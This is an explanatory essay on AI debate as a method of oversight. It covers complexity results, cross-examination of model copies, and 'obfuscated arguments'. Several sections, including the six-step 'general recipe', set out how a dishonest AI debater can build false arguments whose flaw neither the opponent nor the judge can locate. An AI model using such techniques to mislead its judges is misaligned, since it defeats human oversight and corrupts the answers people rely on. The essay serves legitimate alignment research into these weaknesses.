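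Copies from the last round would be no use, since by then the dishonest debater knows that only steps 5 and 6 matter.

In the full-sized version, every entry in the table is a memory state too long to read, and the search takes n rounds. The last step is still easy to judge, because one step of a computation reads and changes only a few bits. Barnes and colleagues write out the case in which the copies favour one answer for every bit. The argument also holds for an exact tie, because half the copies will then contradict whichever answer the dishonest debater gives.

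### From PSPACE to NEXP

Complexity theorists classify questions by how quickly the resources needed to answer them grow as the questions get longer. Growth is polynomial if it follows a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Exponential growth is far faster and can double the resources needed with each added symbol. To apply this to debate, researchers replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time.

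| Procedure | Class | Questions the judge can settle, given perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser presents a proof | NP | Those where a "yes" has a proof of polynomial length |
| Debate | PSPACE | Those a computer could answer with polynomial memory, however long it took |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Those where a "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long |

The last two rows are the results of Irving and colleagues and of Barnes and colleagues. NEXP contains every question in PSPACE, and complexity theorists have long believed it contains many more.

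Ordinary debate can't go beyond PSPACE because both debaters see every move. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, cite an older result that PSPACE corresponds to two-player games of polynomial length in which nothing is hidden. A computer can work out who wins such a game by following a line of play to the end, then backing up to try the next. This may take exponentially long, but the computer only has to store one line of play at a time. Cross-examination hides part of the game from the copies, so this method no longer works.

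Map colouring illustrates what a NEXP question is like. Suppose a short program computes which regions share a border on a map with 2<sup>50</sup> regions, more than a quadrillion. The question is whether the map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match. A valid colouring would prove that it can, but would be far too long to read.

Alice says that a colouring exists. If she is wrong, some pair of neighbouring regions must share a colour, whatever colours her copies give. Bob finds such a pair and asks one copy for the colour of the first region and another copy for the colour of the second. If he asked a single copy about both, it could pick two different colours. Separate copies don't know which border Bob is checking, so they have to answer as if they were reading from one finished map. If they answer inconsistently, he can repeat a question until he has a contradiction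 to show the judge.

Complexity theorists knew that separating witnesses helps expose lies long before anyone proposed AI debate. In an interactive proof, a judge with little computing power questions a powerful prover that may be lying. The judge can check exactly the questions in PSPACE with one prover, and exactly those in NEXP with two provers who cannot communicate, a theorem from around 1990 known as MIP = NEXP. The second prover helps because a single prover can adapt each answer to all the earlier questions, and the judge can use the other prover to test whether it is doing so.

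In those proofs, the judge has to catch errors without an opponent's help. Checking a random border on the map would almost never reveal a single clash among a quadrillion regions, so the provers must encode the colouring in an algebraic form that spreads any error over many places. In a debate, Bob can name the border where the colours clash. This difference matters for questions that depend on human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about interactive proofs can fail when a computation consults a black box, such as a person's opinion, but that competing debaters can still help a judge check such computations.

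Their 2023 paper also shows that separate copies reduce how much the judge has to read on more modest problems. In their protocol without cross-examination, the judge examines a full snapshot of the memory in each round. For a computation with a million steps and a million bits of memory, the judge reads about twenty snapshots, or twenty million bits. With cross-examination, the judge reads only the few bits involved in one disputed step, however much memory the computation uses. For language models, they suggest running several copies or removing the earlier messages before asking the question.

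Barnes and colleagues give a proof of the rise to NEXP in a separate document, *Complexity theory of team games without secrets*. One reader found the proof hard to parse and asked for a statement in standard terms. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, compares methods for supervising AI, including debate with cross-examination. By his definition, a method reaches a complexity class if a judge who knows that the model plays optimally can trust its answer to every question in the class, even if the judge cannot verify any particular answer.

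Some newer protocols have no cross-examination. One is prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol in which one side assigns probabilities to the other's claims. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem whether researchers can bring counterarguments and cross-examination back into this protocol. It also asks whether techniques from multi-prover proofs would help.

### Unlimited power and shared knowledge

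Like the PSPACE result, the NEXP result assumes unlimited computing power. Bob has to find one clashing border among more than a quadrillion regions. In the long computation, the honest debater has to know the correct memory state at each midpoint and compare it with the copies' majority answers. At n = 200, no computer could finish running the program.

A reader of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* concluded from this that if no physical machine can play these games optimally, proofs about optimal play don't show that any machine we could build is safe. Another reader replied that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows and are a poor guide to how hard any particular case is. For example, a person can solve a tiny logic puzzle of a theoretically hard kind but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is theoretically easy. The second reader added that a guarantee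 about ideal play is still some reason for trust, just as engineers trust a learning algorithm more if they know it would reach the best strategy with unlimited data and computing power.

The second answer is reasonable if a somewhat weaker player does only somewhat worse, but debate may not work that way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a dishonest debater may need only polynomial time to produce an argument that would take the honest debater exponential time to refute.

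Barnes and colleagues also assume that the honest debater knows how its opponent's copies would answer any question, including how often they would give each answer if they were inconsistent. In the prime-counting debate, the honest debater could just ask the copies, because only one definition was in doubt. In the long computation, it would have to ask about every bit of an enormous memory state at each midpoint, because the copies' record may be wrong in only one bit. So the honest debater has to find the false step by predicting the copies' answers, and needs to question them only at the end, to get an answer it can quote.

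The reader who doubted that copies would know what their opponents know compared the debaters to two copies of one person racing to solve different puzzles. Each can see both puzzles and even follow the other's thinking, but it makes sense for each to spend all their time on their own puzzle. At the end, neither knows what the other has discovered.

The reply was that the debaters would share activations as well as weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Two copies of a model always have the same weights, but their activations can differ if they run separately. The idea was to build a single model with two output parts, one for each debater, or more realistically one output part used twice.

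This addresses the puzzle race, because the two debaters would no longer be working separately. But training would still have to teach the honest debater to find and use what the model had computed for its opponent. According to the reply, such details were fairly uncertain, though less uncertain than whether anything along these lines would work at all. Even if sharing worked perfectly, it would give the honest debater only what the dishonest debater had worked out.

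## How to build a false argument without knowing where it breaks

A dishonest debater can build a false argument without knowing where it fails. It splits a false claim into two parts that would together prove it, chosen so that neither debater can tell which one is false. Splitting the parts again in the same way can extend the argument to any size and make the false step harder to find. The four examples that Barnes and her colleagues gave in their accounts of the OpenAI work involve a number that is hard to factor, a logic puzzle, a count that is slightly too high and a question about water pipes.

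### A number with no known factors

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. It is the product of two large primes, and the security of much internet encryption has depended on the difficulty of factoring numbers like it. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a test that reports that the number is composite, meaning not prime, and then argues that the test is reliable:

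1. A certain lemma, L, is true.
2. If L is true, the test is always right when it calls a number composite.

The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

A test can show that a number is composite without revealing any of its factors. Barnes and Christiano don't specify a test, but one based on Fermat's little theorem would work. If N is prime and does not divide a, then a<sup>N−1</sup> leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. Any other remainder proves that N is composite. For example, 2<sup>76</sup> leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 77, which proves that 77 is composite without using its factors, 7 and 11. For RSA-2048, a computer can find the remainder in a fraction of a second by squaring about two thousand times and keeping only the remainder each time.

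Finding the factors is much harder. Two new records were set in September 2026. Eric Lu announced the factors of RSA-260 on 3 September, as Cook reported in *New RSA number factored* (2026). On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 with help from the company's model Claude and published both primes in *RSA-896* (2026). The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes the records to better use of graphics processors (GPUs), not to a mathematical breakthrough. RSA-260 is named for its length in decimal digits, and RSA-896 for its length in bits.

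| Number | Length in bits | Factors published | Reported or estimated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | 2,700 years on one ordinary processor core |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | 13.5 years on one GPU |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | 30 years on one GPU |
| RSA-2048 | 2,048 | Not as of 1 December 2026 | About a trillion years on one GPU |

The last figure is an extrapolation from the best published method, so a better method could make it irrelevant. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised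 people to assume that anything using RSA was affected. No AI company had publicly announced an algorithm that cracks RSA when Tangermann wrote *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (2026) on 3 December. The factors of RSA-2048 are therefore still unpublished, but someone may now be able to compute them. A debater that could do so would know which claim to challenge, and the example would need a harder problem.

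In this example, neither debater can factor RSA-2048. The dishonest debater knows that the number is composite, so it knows that its argument is false, but it doesn't know where the factors are. It chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two claims are equally likely to be true. The honest debater can only reply that at least one of the claims must be wrong.

As stated, the argument lets the honest debater identify a false claim by comparing X with the number's square root. A product of two different primes has one factor below its square root and one above it, so the second claim must be false if X is below the square root, and the first must be false if X is above it. The dishonest debater can prevent this by limiting its claims to factors up to the square root, since every composite number has at least one there. It then claims that there are none below X and none between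 X and the square root. For RSA-2048, exactly one of these claims is false, and the honest debater doesn't know which.

If the honest debater always knew which half to challenge, it could factor the number. Suppose the two primes are about equally long, as in RSA-896. Each correct choice halves the range containing the smaller prime, so about a thousand correct choices would identify it. A debater guessing at each split would have about a one in 2<sup>1000</sup> chance of succeeding, where 2<sup>1000</sup> is a 302-digit number.

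The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same trick without the halving. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into a long list of intervals and claims to know, for each one, that it contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false. The list is easy to write, but the honest debater has no better way to find a false claim than to search the intervals one by one, and each is far too wide to search.

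Barnes and colleagues had already described the general pattern in early 2020. Suppose an honest debater can prove that some string of zeros and ones has a certain property, but can't produce the string. The dishonest debater claims that no such string exists and repeatedly splits the possibilities in half. If only one string of length 100 has the property, an honest debater who picks a random half each time will almost certainly end up with a case that doesn't contain it, where the dishonest debater's claim is true.

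Barnes and Christiano did not think the RSA example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look very different. The honest debater may be able to convince the judge that a mistake in the proof about the test would be easy to find, whereas a mistake in the claims about factors would not. Failure to find a mistake would then count in favour of the first argument but not the second. Barnes and Christiano thought it should be possible to recognise arguments like the dishonest one and forbid them. One reader also asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest argument. With Fermat's test, a patient judge probably could, because the proof of the theorem fits on a page.

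They worried about cases where the two arguments look more alike. They pointed out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, even though a proof is supposed to be easier to check than most arguments.

### Hiding one false statement with coin tosses

Barnes and Christiano also give a construction in formal logic that shows how a single flaw can move down an argument tree. Its statements are as likely to be true as false, like coin tosses that neither debater has looked at, where A means that the first coin landed heads, B that the second did, and so on.

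The dishonest debater wants to prove F, which is false. It claims:

1. A is true.
2. A implies F.

In logic, "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So the first claim is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. Exactly one claim is false, but the debater doesn't know which because it hasn't seen the coin.

It then defends each claim with a new coin. For A it uses B:

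- 1.1: B implies A.
- 1.2: If B implies A, then A is true.

For "A implies F" it uses C:

- 2.1: C implies that A implies F.
- 2.2: If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F.

In each pair, the two statements together prove the claim above them. The whole argument is therefore valid in form, so any flaw must be in the four statements at the bottom, exactly one of which is always false.

| Coins | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
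|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false, B true | False | True | True | True |
| A false, B false | True | False | True | True |
| A true, C true | True | True | False | True |
| A true, C false | True | True | True | False |

In the first row, B is true and A is false, so "B implies A" is false. Statement 1.2 begins with that false statement, and an implication with a false beginning counts as true. On the other side of the tree, "A implies F" is true because A is false, so any implication that ends with it is also true. These results don't depend on the value of C.

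If the coins are fair and independent, each row has a probability of one quarter, so each statement is the false one a quarter of the time. The dishonest debater can work out this table in advance, so it knows that its argument contains exactly one false statement. It would have to look at the coins to find out which one.

The debater can repeat this step at any depth. To defend a claim P, the debater takes a new coin D and claims both "D implies P" and "if D implies P, then P". If P is true, both statements are true. If P is false, exactly one is false, and D determines which. Each level therefore doubles the number of statements but leaves the number of false ones unchanged. A tree with d levels that defends a false claim has 2<sup>d</sup> statements at the bottom, one of which is false.

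The odd-looking second statement matters because it helps keep the flaw rare. With it, the subclaims are sure to be true whenever the claim above them is true. At the top of the tree, the debater defended F more simply, by claiming A and "A implies F". If it defended every claim that way, it would often support a true claim with a false coin, adding flaws to sound parts of the tree. A false claim would always have one false part, and a true claim would have one half the time. If x is the share of false statements at one level, the expected share at the next would be (1 + x)/4. Starting from the false claim F, the share would fall from 1 to 1/2, then to 3/8, and approach 1/3. An opponent who guessed at every split would then reach a false statement about one time in three.

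### The odds of a random search

A tree with twenty levels has 1,048,576 statements at the bottom. A debater who guesses at each split would therefore need about 727,000 independent attempts for an even chance of reaching the false one.

Guessing slightly better doesn't help the honest debater much, because it has to be right at all 20 levels. If it chooses the correct half with probability r each time, it reaches the flaw with probability r<sup>20</sup>.

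| Chance of choosing the correct half at each split | Chance of reaching the flaw after 20 splits |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 60% | 1 in 27,000 |
| 75% | 1 in 315 |
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |

An expert who can tell which half is wrong 75% of the time knows a good deal about the subject but would still lose nearly every debate of this length. At 99%, the expert would usually win. The outcome depends heavily on whether the debaters' knowledge fits the way the dishonest debater has divided up the problem.

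The honest debater could solve the problem quickly by looking at the coins. The full tree uses more than a million, but the debater would need to look at only twenty, one at each level on the path it follows. This is a gap in the example. To see that "B implies A" is false, the judge has to learn that B is true and A is false. If the judge can learn this in the last round, the honest debater could have checked A before the first round and chosen the correct half.

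The coins show how a flaw can end up in one place among a million, but they don't explain why the debaters can't trace it there. A real obfuscated argument needs questions that are hard near the top of the tree and easy at the bottom. Factoring has this property. It is easy to check whether ten particular numbers divide RSA-2048, but infeasible to check every number in a range whose size has hundreds of digits.

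### Spreading a small error over a long count

In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the debaters want to count how many numbers in a long range have some property. This problem also gets easier as the pieces get smaller, because the debaters can count exactly in short ranges. For longer ranges, they have only a heuristic whose estimates are right on average but usually a little off. They also happen to know the exact total for a few long ranges.

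Suppose both debaters know that a range contains 1,000 such numbers, and the dishonest debater claims that it contains 1,008. It needs counts for the two halves that add up to its false total, so it proceeds as follows:

1. It uses the heuristic to estimate the halves, and gets 497 and 505.
2. These add up to 1,002, which is 6 short of 1,008.
3. It adds 3 to each estimate and claims exact counts of 500 and 508.

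If the true counts are 496 and 504, each claim is 4 too high, but neither debater knows this. The honest debater can run the same heuristic, but it will find that both claims exceed the estimates by the same amount, so it has no reason to suspect one half more than the other. If the dishonest debater had put the whole difference in one half, the heuristic would have made that half look more suspicious.

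The dishonest debater then treats each half the same way. If the original error is k, the average error per range after j splits is k/2<sup>j</sup>. An error of 8 shrinks to an average of 4, then 2, then 1. Once the average falls below one, most ranges have exactly the right count and a few are wrong, because counts are whole numbers.

In a longer problem with twenty splits, an initial error of 8 leaves an average error of 8/1,048,576 in each range at the bottom. If every remaining mistake is an overcount of one, eight of the million or so ranges are wrong, and a random descent finds one about once in 131,000 attempts. An initial error of 1,000 raises the chance to about one in 1,049. Barnes and colleagues give the general rule that the honest debater will probably miss every error if there are many more splits than log<sub>2</sub>(k), where k is the initial error, because each random choice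 rules out finding half of the remaining errors. The value of log<sub>2</sub>(k) is 3 for an error of 8 and about 10 for an error of 1,000.

In this construction the dishonest debater chose k, so it knows the size of its lie but not where the excess ends up. That depends on the true counts in ranges it has never counted.

The trick needs a very good heuristic. Barnes and colleagues say it should be fairly accurate, which is hard to achieve for some familiar problems, such as counting primes. Ranges of a thousand numbers near one billion contain about 48 primes on average, but the count in a given range can easily differ from this by several. A dishonest debater who relied on the average would make false claims about most of the short ranges, some too high and some too low. The errors might add up to only 8 over the whole range, but nearly every path through the tree would end in a count that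 the honest debater could refute. To hide the lie, the dishonest debater needs a heuristic that gives exactly the right count for most ranges just above the size the debaters can count, even though neither debater can prove those counts.

### The two pipes

Barnes's debate with herself about the water pipes shows the problem without any mathematics designed to produce it. Since the jets had to reach equally far without friction, any good argument for unequal jets had to involve friction or some other loss of energy. The dishonest side's argument did not:

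1. By Bernoulli's principle, the pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, provided that it stays at the same height and loses no energy.
2. Applied to the pipes, the principle suggests that one of them has a higher pressure than the other.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt further.
4. So the water from that pipe squirts further.

The argument relied on a principle that assumes no energy is lost, but its conclusion is impossible unless some energy is lost. Barnes couldn't say which step to reject.

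Step 3 is a likely source of the error. How far the water squirts depends on its speed as it leaves the pipe. Slow water at high pressure speeds up as the pressure drops at the opening, while water at lower pressure was already moving faster. If neither loses energy and both start from the same height, they should leave at the same speed, so pressure alone is a poor guide to how far the water squirts.

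This argument has only four steps, far fewer than a tree with a million statements, so the honest side could have challenged each one in turn. The difficulty was recognising the mistake even when looking straight at it. Barnes and colleagues treated long arguments and confusing ones as versions of the same problem, since in both cases the honest debater doesn't know what to challenge. But the two may need different remedies, because more computing power helps a debater search a long argument and may not help one who lacks the right concept.

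One person wrote both sides, so the example also can't show that a second physicist would have missed the error. It is a better model of debate between two copies of one AI system, because if one copy lacks the insight that would expose a mistake, the other lacks it too.

### The general recipe

Barnes and Christiano turned these examples into a method for defending any answer, whether or not the debater believes it:

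1. Start with the answer to be defended.
2. Find a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure the subclaim has enough substance that, if it is false, assuming it would help to support the answer.
4. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
5. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
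6. When the opponent challenges either part, defend that part in the same way.

The claims about RSA-2048 fit this description. Suppose a debater is defending the answer that the number is prime, and the subclaim is that it has no prime factor below X. The subclaim is certainly true if the number is prime, and if the number is composite, X can be chosen so that the subclaim is true about half the time. The subclaim also advances the argument, because once the judge accepts it, the debater only has to rule out factors between X and the number's square root. Anyone honestly checking whether a number is prime might also begin by ruling out small factors.

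The 50% in the second step gives as little help as possible to the honest debater, who has to guess whether the subclaim or the inference is wrong. If the subclaim were false 90% of the time, the honest debater would challenge it and usually be right, and if it were true that often, the debater would accept it and challenge the inference instead.

Each guess can go wrong in two ways. The honest debater may challenge a true subclaim, and the dishonest debater then only has to defend the truth for the rest of the debate. Or the honest debater may accept a false subclaim and challenge the inference. The dishonest debater can then use that subclaim as a premise, which makes false conclusions easier to defend. Barnes and Christiano expected that after many rounds the dishonest debater would either be defending something true or have collected many false claims it could assume.

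The debater can follow the recipe without knowing which of its claims are false. But it has to judge how likely each subclaim would be if its answer were wrong, which takes a kind of self-knowledge. It also has to find a new subclaim at every level that meets all of these conditions, which is easy with coin tosses but may be very hard with icebergs.

### How widely the recipe works

Barnes and Christiano published argument trees of this kind for several physics questions. A reader summarized the finding as a general claim that an expert can usually defend a false answer with an argument that doesn't immediately look suspicious and whose flaw an equally competent expert can't identify. The reader found this surprising and wondered whether it was specific to physics. According to the reply, the summary was right except that the argument only has to look acceptable to the judge, even if another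 expert finds it suspicious.

The same reader noticed that, in an example involving a ball attached to a pole, the honest debater had spread its doubts equally over the parts of the dishonest argument, as would someone who knew nothing about the problem except that the conclusion was false. If the example is typical, the recipe can make an expert's knowledge of the subject useless for finding the flaw, even though the expert still knows the right answer.

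By 2025 Barnes was less sure that the recipe worked for arbitrary claims. She thought it plausible that her sketch would fail under some relatively weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. She did not specify these assumptions, but the examples suggest a possible difficulty. The coins are independent, so seeing one reveals nothing about the others. An expert's knowledge of floating ice is much more connected. A claim about pressure has consequences for forces, volumes and energy, some of which the expert may be able to check quickly. A subclaim that seems as likely to be true as false on its own may then turn out to be obviously false when the expert compares it with something else. Over twenty levels, the dishonest debater would need to avoid this repeatedly, although an honest debater with a 90% chance of recognising the false half at each split would still have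 only a 12% chance of finding the flaw.

A reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argued in 2024 that an obfuscated argument has to spread a small chance of error over many places. This is easy with prime factors, but it may be difficult in many other subjects, and the debaters may be able to tell when it is. The reader suggested trying to build an obfuscated argument against a primality test to see whether something prevents it. The reader also thought it might be hard to invent a false translation that didn't soon contradict itself, even in one of the hardest cases, where a model has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation.

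The reply distinguished weak obfuscated arguments from strong ones. Weak ones are probably common. Whenever someone asks for the best example of something, a debater can offer the best it has found so far while suspecting that more work would turn up a better one. An opponent with more computing time can often win such a debate by finding the better example, and researchers can test for the problem by checking whether the answer changes when one side gets more time. Factoring is different because there is a wide gap between knowing nothing about a factor and finding one. A little more time doesn't produce part of a factor, so the honest debater has nothing to show until it has solved the whole problem. To show that debate is safe from strong obfuscated arguments, researchers would have to prove that such wide gaps occur only in problems with extra structure that the honest debater can use.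 The post offers one candidate for that structure, but also gives a problem that lacks it.

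## Why questions cannot bring out a flaw that neither debater can find

Cross-examination is supposed to make a dishonest debater either contradict itself or commit to an argument whose flaw its opponent can attack. The debater who claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors smaller than itself avoids both. It can state its argument precisely, and every copy of it can give the same answers when questioned, but its opponent still won't know which step to challenge.

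### Questioning the debater about RSA-2048

Suppose neither debater can factor RSA-2048. The dishonest debater picks a round number X, say 15 followed by 307 zeros, which is a little below the square root of RSA-2048. If the two primes are equally long, the smaller one is roughly as likely to be below X as above it. The dishonest debater claims there is no prime factor below X and none between X and the square root. Exactly one of these claims is false, and the honest debater can question saved copies of the dishonest debater before deciding which claim to challenge.

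The questioner might begin by asking about the wording, because an unclear phrase hid the error in the debate about primes between 5 and 10. Every copy of the dishonest debater says that a prime factor is a prime that divides the number with no remainder. Whether "below X" includes X makes no difference, since X is even and so can't be prime. An honest mathematician would give the same answers. The dishonest debater doesn't need an ambiguous phrase, because the flaw stays hidden even when the words have their ordinary meaning.

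The honest debater then asks which claim is weaker. The copies say they are equally sure of both. This conceals their belief that one claim is false, but the comparison is true because they have no more reason to doubt one than the other. Any number of copies could give this answer without contradicting each other.

Linked questions don't help either. One copy says that there are no prime factors below X, another that there are none between X and the square root, and a third that there are none in the whole range. These answers are consistent, so comparing them doesn't reveal the flaw. In the iceberg debate, the dishonest debater needed a different meaning for each line of attack, so it mattered that the copies didn't know which line the honest debater would choose. Here, the same answers defend both claims, and a copy would give them even if it knew how the debate had continued.

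The debater has more trouble explaining how it knows that there are no factors below X. It can't say that it tried every number below X, since no computer could. But it can say that the claim depends on claims about smaller ranges, which it is ready to defend. Alice's counts in the prime-counting debate depend on smaller counts in the same way, and Alice may be telling the truth.

The honest debater could also ask the copies for the remainder in Fermat's test, which shows that RSA-2048 is composite. If they give a false remainder, the honest debater can show the calculation. If they give the true one, they have to attack the proof that the test works. Barnes and Christiano imagine the dishonest debater making this attack by saying that the proof must contain a mistake but that it doesn't know where. The honest debater could already run the test before asking any questions, and it still can't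 say which claim about factors is false.

The dishonest debater has now committed to every detail of its argument, but the honest debater can't use that commitment without knowing where the smaller prime is. The honest debater also has no contradiction to quote, because no copy can contradict the dishonest debater, however many are asked.

### Asking about one claim on the assumption that another is true

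The honest debater thinks each claim is 50% likely to be true and is certain that they are not both true. If it tells the judge only that each is 50% likely, the judge might treat them as independent and conclude that the whole argument has a 25% chance of being right. Barnes and Christiano therefore ask debaters to answer each question assuming that the earlier claims in the same argument are true. The honest debater can then say that the claim about factors below X is 50% likely, and that the other claim has no chance of being true if this one is.

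The difference grows as the dishonest debater divides the range further. Suppose it makes four claims, each saying that a particular range contains no factor, and the smaller prime is equally likely to be in any of the four ranges. The honest debater would give these probabilities:

| Range | Chance that it contains no factor | Chance that it contains no factor if the earlier ranges contain none |
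|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 67% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 0% |

Multiplying the probabilities in the middle column gives the argument a 32% chance of being right. The same mistake with a million ranges gives about 37%. Multiplying the probabilities in the last column gives zero, which is the chance the honest debater gives it.

The dishonest debater's copies can say 100% for every range, which is also consistent. The debaters now disagree completely about range 4, but continuing there may not settle the debate, because the honest debater's 0% applies only if the first three ranges are empty. If the judge could search range 4, there would be a 75% chance of finding no factor there, and the dishonest debater's claim about that range would be true. The honest debater would not have made a mistake, because the factor would be in one of the other ranges, but proving this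 would require searching those too. Conditional questions help the honest debater describe its doubts accurately, but they concentrate the disagreement in whichever range comes last, wherever the factor is.

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers. Four ranges have 16 combinations, and the estimator could assign 25% to each of the four in which exactly one claim is false. The prover, who made the argument, then has to say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. It can't do this reliably, because it doesn't know where the factor is either.

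Brown-Cohen and colleagues originally used conditional probabilities to define which arguments were too delicate for this protocol, and this led to an error in their main theorem. Their corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

### The same questions to an honest debater

Now suppose that the honest debater has the long argument. It defends a true theorem with a proof of about a million steps, and the dishonest debater says that there is a mistake somewhere. The judge might compare the two cases as follows:

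| Subject | False argument about RSA-2048 | True proof |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the words | All copies give the same clear definitions | All copies give the same clear definitions |
| Weakest step | No step stands out | No step stands out |
| Whether one step holds if the others do | Yes | Yes |
| How the debater knows that a step is true | It follows from smaller steps | It follows from smaller steps |
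| Result of checking a small step at random | Almost always true | Always true |
| The opponent's objection | There is a flaw, but I can't find it | There is a flaw, but I can't find it |

The judge can tell a flawed argument from a sound one only by checking steps, and those checks will almost always miss the flaw. If one step in 1,048,576 is false, a judge who checks a thousand at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

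The judge learns little more from cross-examining the opponent. An honest opponent's copies say that each step is very likely to be true but that at least one must be false. A dishonest opponent's copies can say the same about a correct proof. Neither opponent has to name a suspicious step, so its copies won't contradict each other by naming different ones.

Honest arguments in real debates can look even less reassuring than this imaginary proof. Barnes and Christiano published some partial argument trees for correct answers to physics problems. Two of the trees contained around 30 claims each, although less than half of each was complete. The debaters' largest disagreement about any final step was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable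 to expect. In an honest argument about three icebergs, they judged that the honest debater would probably lose if the debate ended at one particular claim. It would have to reorganise that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg.

Asking for probabilities creates another difficulty. Suppose a kind of claim is true 98% of the time, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to what turns out to be true, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore use a scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Under a logarithmic version, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points in each of the 98 cases but loses about 5.3 in each of the other two, and finishes about 8.6 points behind. This works when mistakes turn up twice in a hundred checks, but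 in an obfuscated argument with a million small steps, the penalty would come about once in a million checks.

The judge can still ask how hard it would be to find a mistake. A program that checked one step per second would need about 12 days to check the whole long proof. If the debaters have time for this, an honest opponent would already have named the false step, so an opponent who can't name one is probably bluffing. For RSA-2048, the only known way to show which claim is false is to find a factor. The judge can therefore use this question to tell the two arguments apart, but only if the judge knows what a complete check involves.

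### What a successful interrogation would imply

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* represents a debater's expertise as a black box that returns "yes", "no" or "I don't know". It returns "I don't know" when asked whether a given range contains a factor of RSA-2048, but the dishonest debater tells the judge "no" anyway. Both debaters have the same black box, so an honest debater who questions a copy of its opponent is consulting a source it has already tried, through a debater who wants to mislead it.

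Barnes and Christiano point out that an honest debater who always knew which half to challenge could factor the number. They don't apply this reasoning to cross-examination, but it extends naturally:

1. Suppose the honest debater can reliably locate the flaw by asking m questions.
2. Each copy uses at most T units of computing to answer, and the honest debater uses W units to choose the questions and interpret the answers.
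3. A single program can run the honest debater and the copies together. It locates the flaw at a total cost of at most W + mT.
4. If no program can locate the flaw at that cost, no such interrogation exists.

When the honest debater does little work itself, the total is about mT. Suppose ten questions were enough to identify the correct half of the range, and each answer took an hour on one graphics processor. Finding the smaller prime would require about a thousand correct choices, so the whole process would take about 10,000 hours, or a little over a year. The best published factoring method would take about a trillion years. Anyone with a copy of the model could factor numbers by questioning it in this way, without a judge.

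Cleverer or more aggressive questions do not help, and neither does watching for hesitation or odd word choices. If the copies hesitated whenever someone mentioned the range containing the factor, that hesitation would itself be a way to find the factor. The same limit applies if the honest debater can read every intermediate result of its opponent's computation, because the computation that produces those results is already counted in T.

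A complete written commitment wouldn't be enough either. One reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate and quote from each other's, which would give the honest debater everything that cross-examination is meant to extract. The reply was that this works if the arguments are short enough to write down. For debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can trust only answers in a class called MA, where a "yes" has a polynomial-length proof that the judge can check quickly using random numbers. MA is thought to be far smaller than NEXP, the class that cross-examination reaches when debaters have unlimited computing power.

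Brown-Cohen and colleagues also combine repeated runs of a debater, but they do so to construct the estimator, which makes many calls to the prover. The estimator needs only moderately more computing than the prover does, and halving the allowed error takes about four times as many calls. It gives probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth, but it still doesn't find the flaw. They prove that such an estimator exists, but their procedure for constructing it can't be run in practice because it needs correct answers that would take exponential computing to obtain.

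### Secrets, extra computing and partial clues

How hard it is to find a flaw depends on what information the copies already have. If the dishonest debater multiplies two large primes and then claims the product is prime, a copy saved at that point has both factors in memory. Factoring the product from scratch may be infeasible, but the copy could state a factor immediately, so the argument about computational difficulty doesn't rule out a successful interrogation.

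Copies that know the number's factors can still all deny that it has any, just as consistently as copies that don't know them. The honest debater has a better chance if the two debaters share activations, as Barnes assumed. It may then be able to find the factors in what its opponent has worked out and challenge the right range without asking anything. If they don't share activations, the factors may stay hidden.

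For physics arguments, nobody knows in advance how much computation it would take to find the flaw. Barnes couldn't find the error in the argument about water pipes, but ten more attempts might have found it. Each copy can do some new thinking as it answers, so ten copies thinking for an hour each add ten hours of thought to the debate, and one copy might notice something useful. The honest debater could have spent those ten hours looking for the flaw itself, but it might not have looked in the same place. The judge may also know something that neither debater does.

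Questions might also improve the honest debater's guesses without identifying the flaw. If the copies' answers raised its chance of picking the correct half from 50% to 60%, reliable success could still be infeasible, as assumed. Over twenty splits, the debater would have only about a 1 in 27,000 chance of reaching the false step, so the questions would have to be much more informative to make a practical difference.

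### Flaws that the dishonest debater has overlooked

Cross-examination can help even when the dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is. For example, a debater may not notice that its argument depends on an ambiguous phrase, but asking what the phrase means can still expose the ambiguity.

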